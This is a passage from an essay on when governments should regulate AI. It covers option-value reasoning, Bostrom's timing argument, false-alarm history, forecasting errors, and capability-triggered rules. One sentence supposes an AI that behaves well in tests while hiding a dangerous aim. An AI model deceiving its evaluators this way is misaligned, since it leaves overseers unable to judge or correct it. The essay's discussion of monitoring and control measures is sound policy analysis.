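But rules written early, on little knowledge, can also be badly aimed, like the EU's 2021 draft, which left out general-purpose models.

### When waiting pays

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of the answer in 1974. They considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley. If nobody can restore the valley afterwards, and people will later know more about its worth, leaving it alone can be right even if the dam looks slightly better on today's estimates. Waiting keeps the choice open, and the benefit of doing so is called option value.

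Both sides of the AI debate can use the argument for waiting. A company may say that governments should wait to regulate because they will soon know more, while a safety campaigner may say that companies should wait to build because nobody can undo a catastrophe. It matters whether regulating too early or building too early would be easier to correct later.

Suppose a rule would cost $20 billion, and there is a 10% chance that it is needed. If it is needed and is never adopted, the loss is $1,000 billion. A government that waits a year will find out for certain whether the danger is real. If the danger is slow, the delay adds $10 billion of damage, and the rule then prevents the rest. If the danger is fast, it becomes too late to prevent the loss before the year is over.

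| Choice | Cost if there is no danger ($ billion) | Cost if the danger is real ($ billion) | Expected cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, and the danger is slow | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Wait, and the danger is fast | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

Waiting is much better than acting now if the danger develops slowly, but much worse if it develops quickly. A government that doesn't know which it faces should wait only if it puts the chance that a real danger would develop quickly below about 17.5%. At that threshold, both choices cost $20 billion on average.

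There may also be a cheaper choice. Suppose that for $2 billion the government could require companies to guard their models' weights and keep the ability to shut the models down, and that this would turn a fast danger into a slow one. The expected cost would then be $5 billion whether the danger was originally fast or slow. Cheap steps that keep later action possible can therefore be worth taking even when an expensive rule isn't.

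The numbers are invented, and the example favors waiting because it assumes that the government would be certain after a year. If an AI behaved well in tests while hiding a dangerous aim, the government might know no more at the end of the year than at the start.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can be badly aimed, and they can also protect the biggest companies from competition. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. Lawmakers can limit this damage by putting the heaviest duties on large companies, as California does with developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

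Rules that delay AI may also delay its benefits to the public. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't think governments should protect existing arrangements for their own sake.

Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, which will delay its effects. AI may design a drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also doubt that AI is close to improving itself without help. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

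If they are right, governments have more time than the growth factors suggest. Two of the three had made a similar argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, partly because hospitals and courts are slow to trust new software with important decisions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that the boldest users set the pace. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. It also named AI companies as the most important users, and they can use a new model for AI research immediately. If the danger begins inside those companies, hospitals' caution gives governments no extra time.

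Kapoor and colleagues want governments to put more effort into resilience, society's ability to absorb damage and recover. Resilience gives governments more time by moving the point of no return further away. It also avoids much of the free-rider problem, because a country that secures its own power grid gets most of the benefit whatever other countries do. However, governments would have to start early, because securing a grid takes years. Nobody knows how well such defences would hold against an AI far more capable than people.

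### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays, which is more surprising because his 2014 book did so much to spread the warning about AI risk. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He reasons that everyone alive today will die anyway, and that a superintelligence might cure ageing.

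In his simplest model, people live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 more if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If P is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any P below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable. His more complicated models account for factors such as safety research and the possibility that a thousandth extra year may be worth less to a person than the first. In many of these models, the best plan is to move quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

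Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a preface to the online version, he says he left out the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. That is a large omission for public policy. Most people want their grandchildren to be born and wouldn't accept a large risk of human extinction in exchange for a longer life. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

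Even if Bostrom's argument is right, governments have plenty to prepare. A short pause at the right moment requires someone who can recognise that moment and has the authority to stop every leading developer. No government has that authority worldwide, and governments could hardly set up the arrangements during the pause itself.

### How often are alarms false?

Many officials hesitate because they are afraid of restricting something harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms for the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. They concluded that only four were false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still unsure about it. In some, governments had never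 regulated at all.

Hansen and Tickner found that only 4 of 88 alleged mistakes were real ones, which suggests that critics exaggerate how often precaution goes wrong. Their review doesn't show what share of all precautions are mistaken, because nobody knows how many precautions the critics had to choose from. Governments have also usually waited for strong evidence, which keeps false alarms rare but makes action late. If they acted on AI as early as the timing condition may require, they should expect to be wrong more often.

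The harm from acting on a false alarm depends on the measure. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the deadly flu of 1918 and vaccinated over 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. The mistake over saccharin did much less harm. Regulators proposed a ban in 1977 after it caused cancer in rats, but Congress blocked them and required a warning label instead. Later research showed that the finding in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

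AI has already had at least one false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake news. It published the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers mocked the company, but the delay did little harm.

In the earlier example, a rule costs $20 billion and prevents a loss of $1,000 billion, so the government could afford 49 false alarms for every real danger and still break even. In practice it couldn't raise that many false alarms, because people would stop believing its warnings.

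### Forecasts that were too slow

A government might try to avoid both false alarms and delay by acting just before the danger arrives, but it would need good forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a range of predictions against 18 months of results. The public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

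| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
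| Expert forecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made the first forecast in August 2025. Suppose a government had responded by immediately starting work on a law, aiming to have it in force before AI scored about 95% on that test. At the EU's pace of 51 months, the law would have been ready in November 2029, well before the date Todd had forecast. But AI reached 94% about 13 months after the forecast was made, so the law would have been about three years late.

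Todd blames the mistakes partly on habitually assuming that the fast progress after 2024 would slow down again. Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, up from 5, and the forecast already looked much too cautious.

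People were better at forecasting AI's effects on the wider world. Todd finds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or national income by now. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that society changes more slowly than the technology does. However, Todd scored forecasts from a single period of rapid progress, so future errors could be in the opposite direction.

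Forecasts can change much faster than laws. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, announced that they all now expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A government that began work on a law that month and took 21 months would finish in August 2028.

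A forecast that is too early leads a government to impose a rule sooner than it had to, while one that is too late may make the rule useless. Governments should therefore plan for an earlier date than the one they think most likely, much as engineers build a dam for a worse flood than they expect.

### Four ways to shorten the lags

Governments can shorten some of the delay without deciding now exactly how dangerous AI is.

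| Measure | Lag it mainly shortens | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Recognition | Clear definitions, protection for staff, officials who can interpret reports | Companies overlook or play down an incident |
| Monitoring of computing power | Recognition and effect | Records of chip sales, access to data centres | Better methods let developers do more with fewer chips |
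| Rules triggered by measured capabilities | Decision | Reliable tests and independent testers | The test is wrong, or the trigger comes too late |
| Laws drafted before a crisis | Decision | Politicians willing to pass them when the time comes | The draft fits the wrong emergency or is never used |

Reporting duties are the easiest rules to introduce, and California and New York already have them. A US environmental law offers a promising precedent. In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the United States began requiring factories to publish how much of each toxic chemical they released. Although the law did not require any cuts, reported releases fell by roughly 45% between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall came from changes in how companies counted releases. But a company can't report what it hasn't understood. OpenAI's staff noticed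 some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack in May 2026, and a reporting deadline of 15 days or 72 hours would have done little good until somebody realised that the behaviour mattered.

Monitoring computing power could reveal a dangerous project before it produces anything, because large data centres take years to build. It could also shorten the effect lag, since officials who know where the chips are can enforce a rule sooner. EU law already presumes that a model is especially risky if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Fixed limits like this go out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer will need only an eighth as much after two years, so a model that would once have exceeded the limit may fall below it. Kolt and colleagues also note that models can gain new abilities from extra computing power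 during use, which a limit on training would miss.

A triggered rule comes into force automatically when a test shows that AI has reached a set level. This removes most of the decision lag, because politicians argue about the rule beforehand. The trigger must leave enough time to respond, so it should be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of 2^(L/d), where L is the response time and d is the time the measured level takes to double.

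Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do a month's work, or about 160 hours, and a government needs six months to respond. With AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubling every four months, it would grow 2.8 times during the response, so the trigger for acting can't be higher than about 57 hours. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and Cotra reports that the model measured at roughly 12 hours could plausibly have had a horizon of 66. Allowing for an error that large lowers the trigger to about 10 hours, which that model had already passed in February 2026. The 160 hours is a guess, but any trigger based on such uncertain tests has to be set very low. Better tests would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

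Even with good access, it can be hard to tell whether a company has met a threshold, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold also depends on whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had, based on the same rules and METR's findings.

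The public couldn't easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a government relying on such a trigger would need a legal right to see the evidence. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if the evidence was ambiguous. If developers could carry on after an unclear result, they would have little reason to make their results clear.

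Drafting laws in advance can save a lot of time. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, partly because the Justice Department already had a list of powers it wanted. Many members had little time to read the bill, and Americans argued for years about the surveillance it allowed. An AI law passed in a panic could have the same weakness, so governments would be wise to debate the draft publicly beforehand and give emergency powers an expiry date.

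The Montreal Protocol has a better design because its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote. The change then binds all of them without new ratification. They have used this power several times as the science improved. An AI treaty could let its members tighten limits in the same way, though countries might be less willing to join if others could outvote them on a technology so valuable.

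Energy policy offers some lessons for passing such laws. The energy researcher writing in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, points out that people accept large projects more readily when they have a say and share in the gains. An Indiana solar farm that met strong opposition now pays millions of dollars in local taxes and land leases. Data centre companies have been slower to learn this, and by one count local opposition has halted or delayed $156 billion of investment in the United States.

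Resources also recommends taxing AI profits and saving part of the money in a public fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil. Norway passed the law for its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996, so it settled the rules before there was any money to fight over. Resources also recommends that governments plan wage insurance and retraining before AI causes mass unemployment, because angry voters might otherwise elect candidates who promise to stop the technology.

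But having a good plan ready isn't enough. Resources notes that economists worked out carbon pricing and better support for displaced workers long ago, but at the federal level these policies are still "resting on bookshelves, gathering dust".
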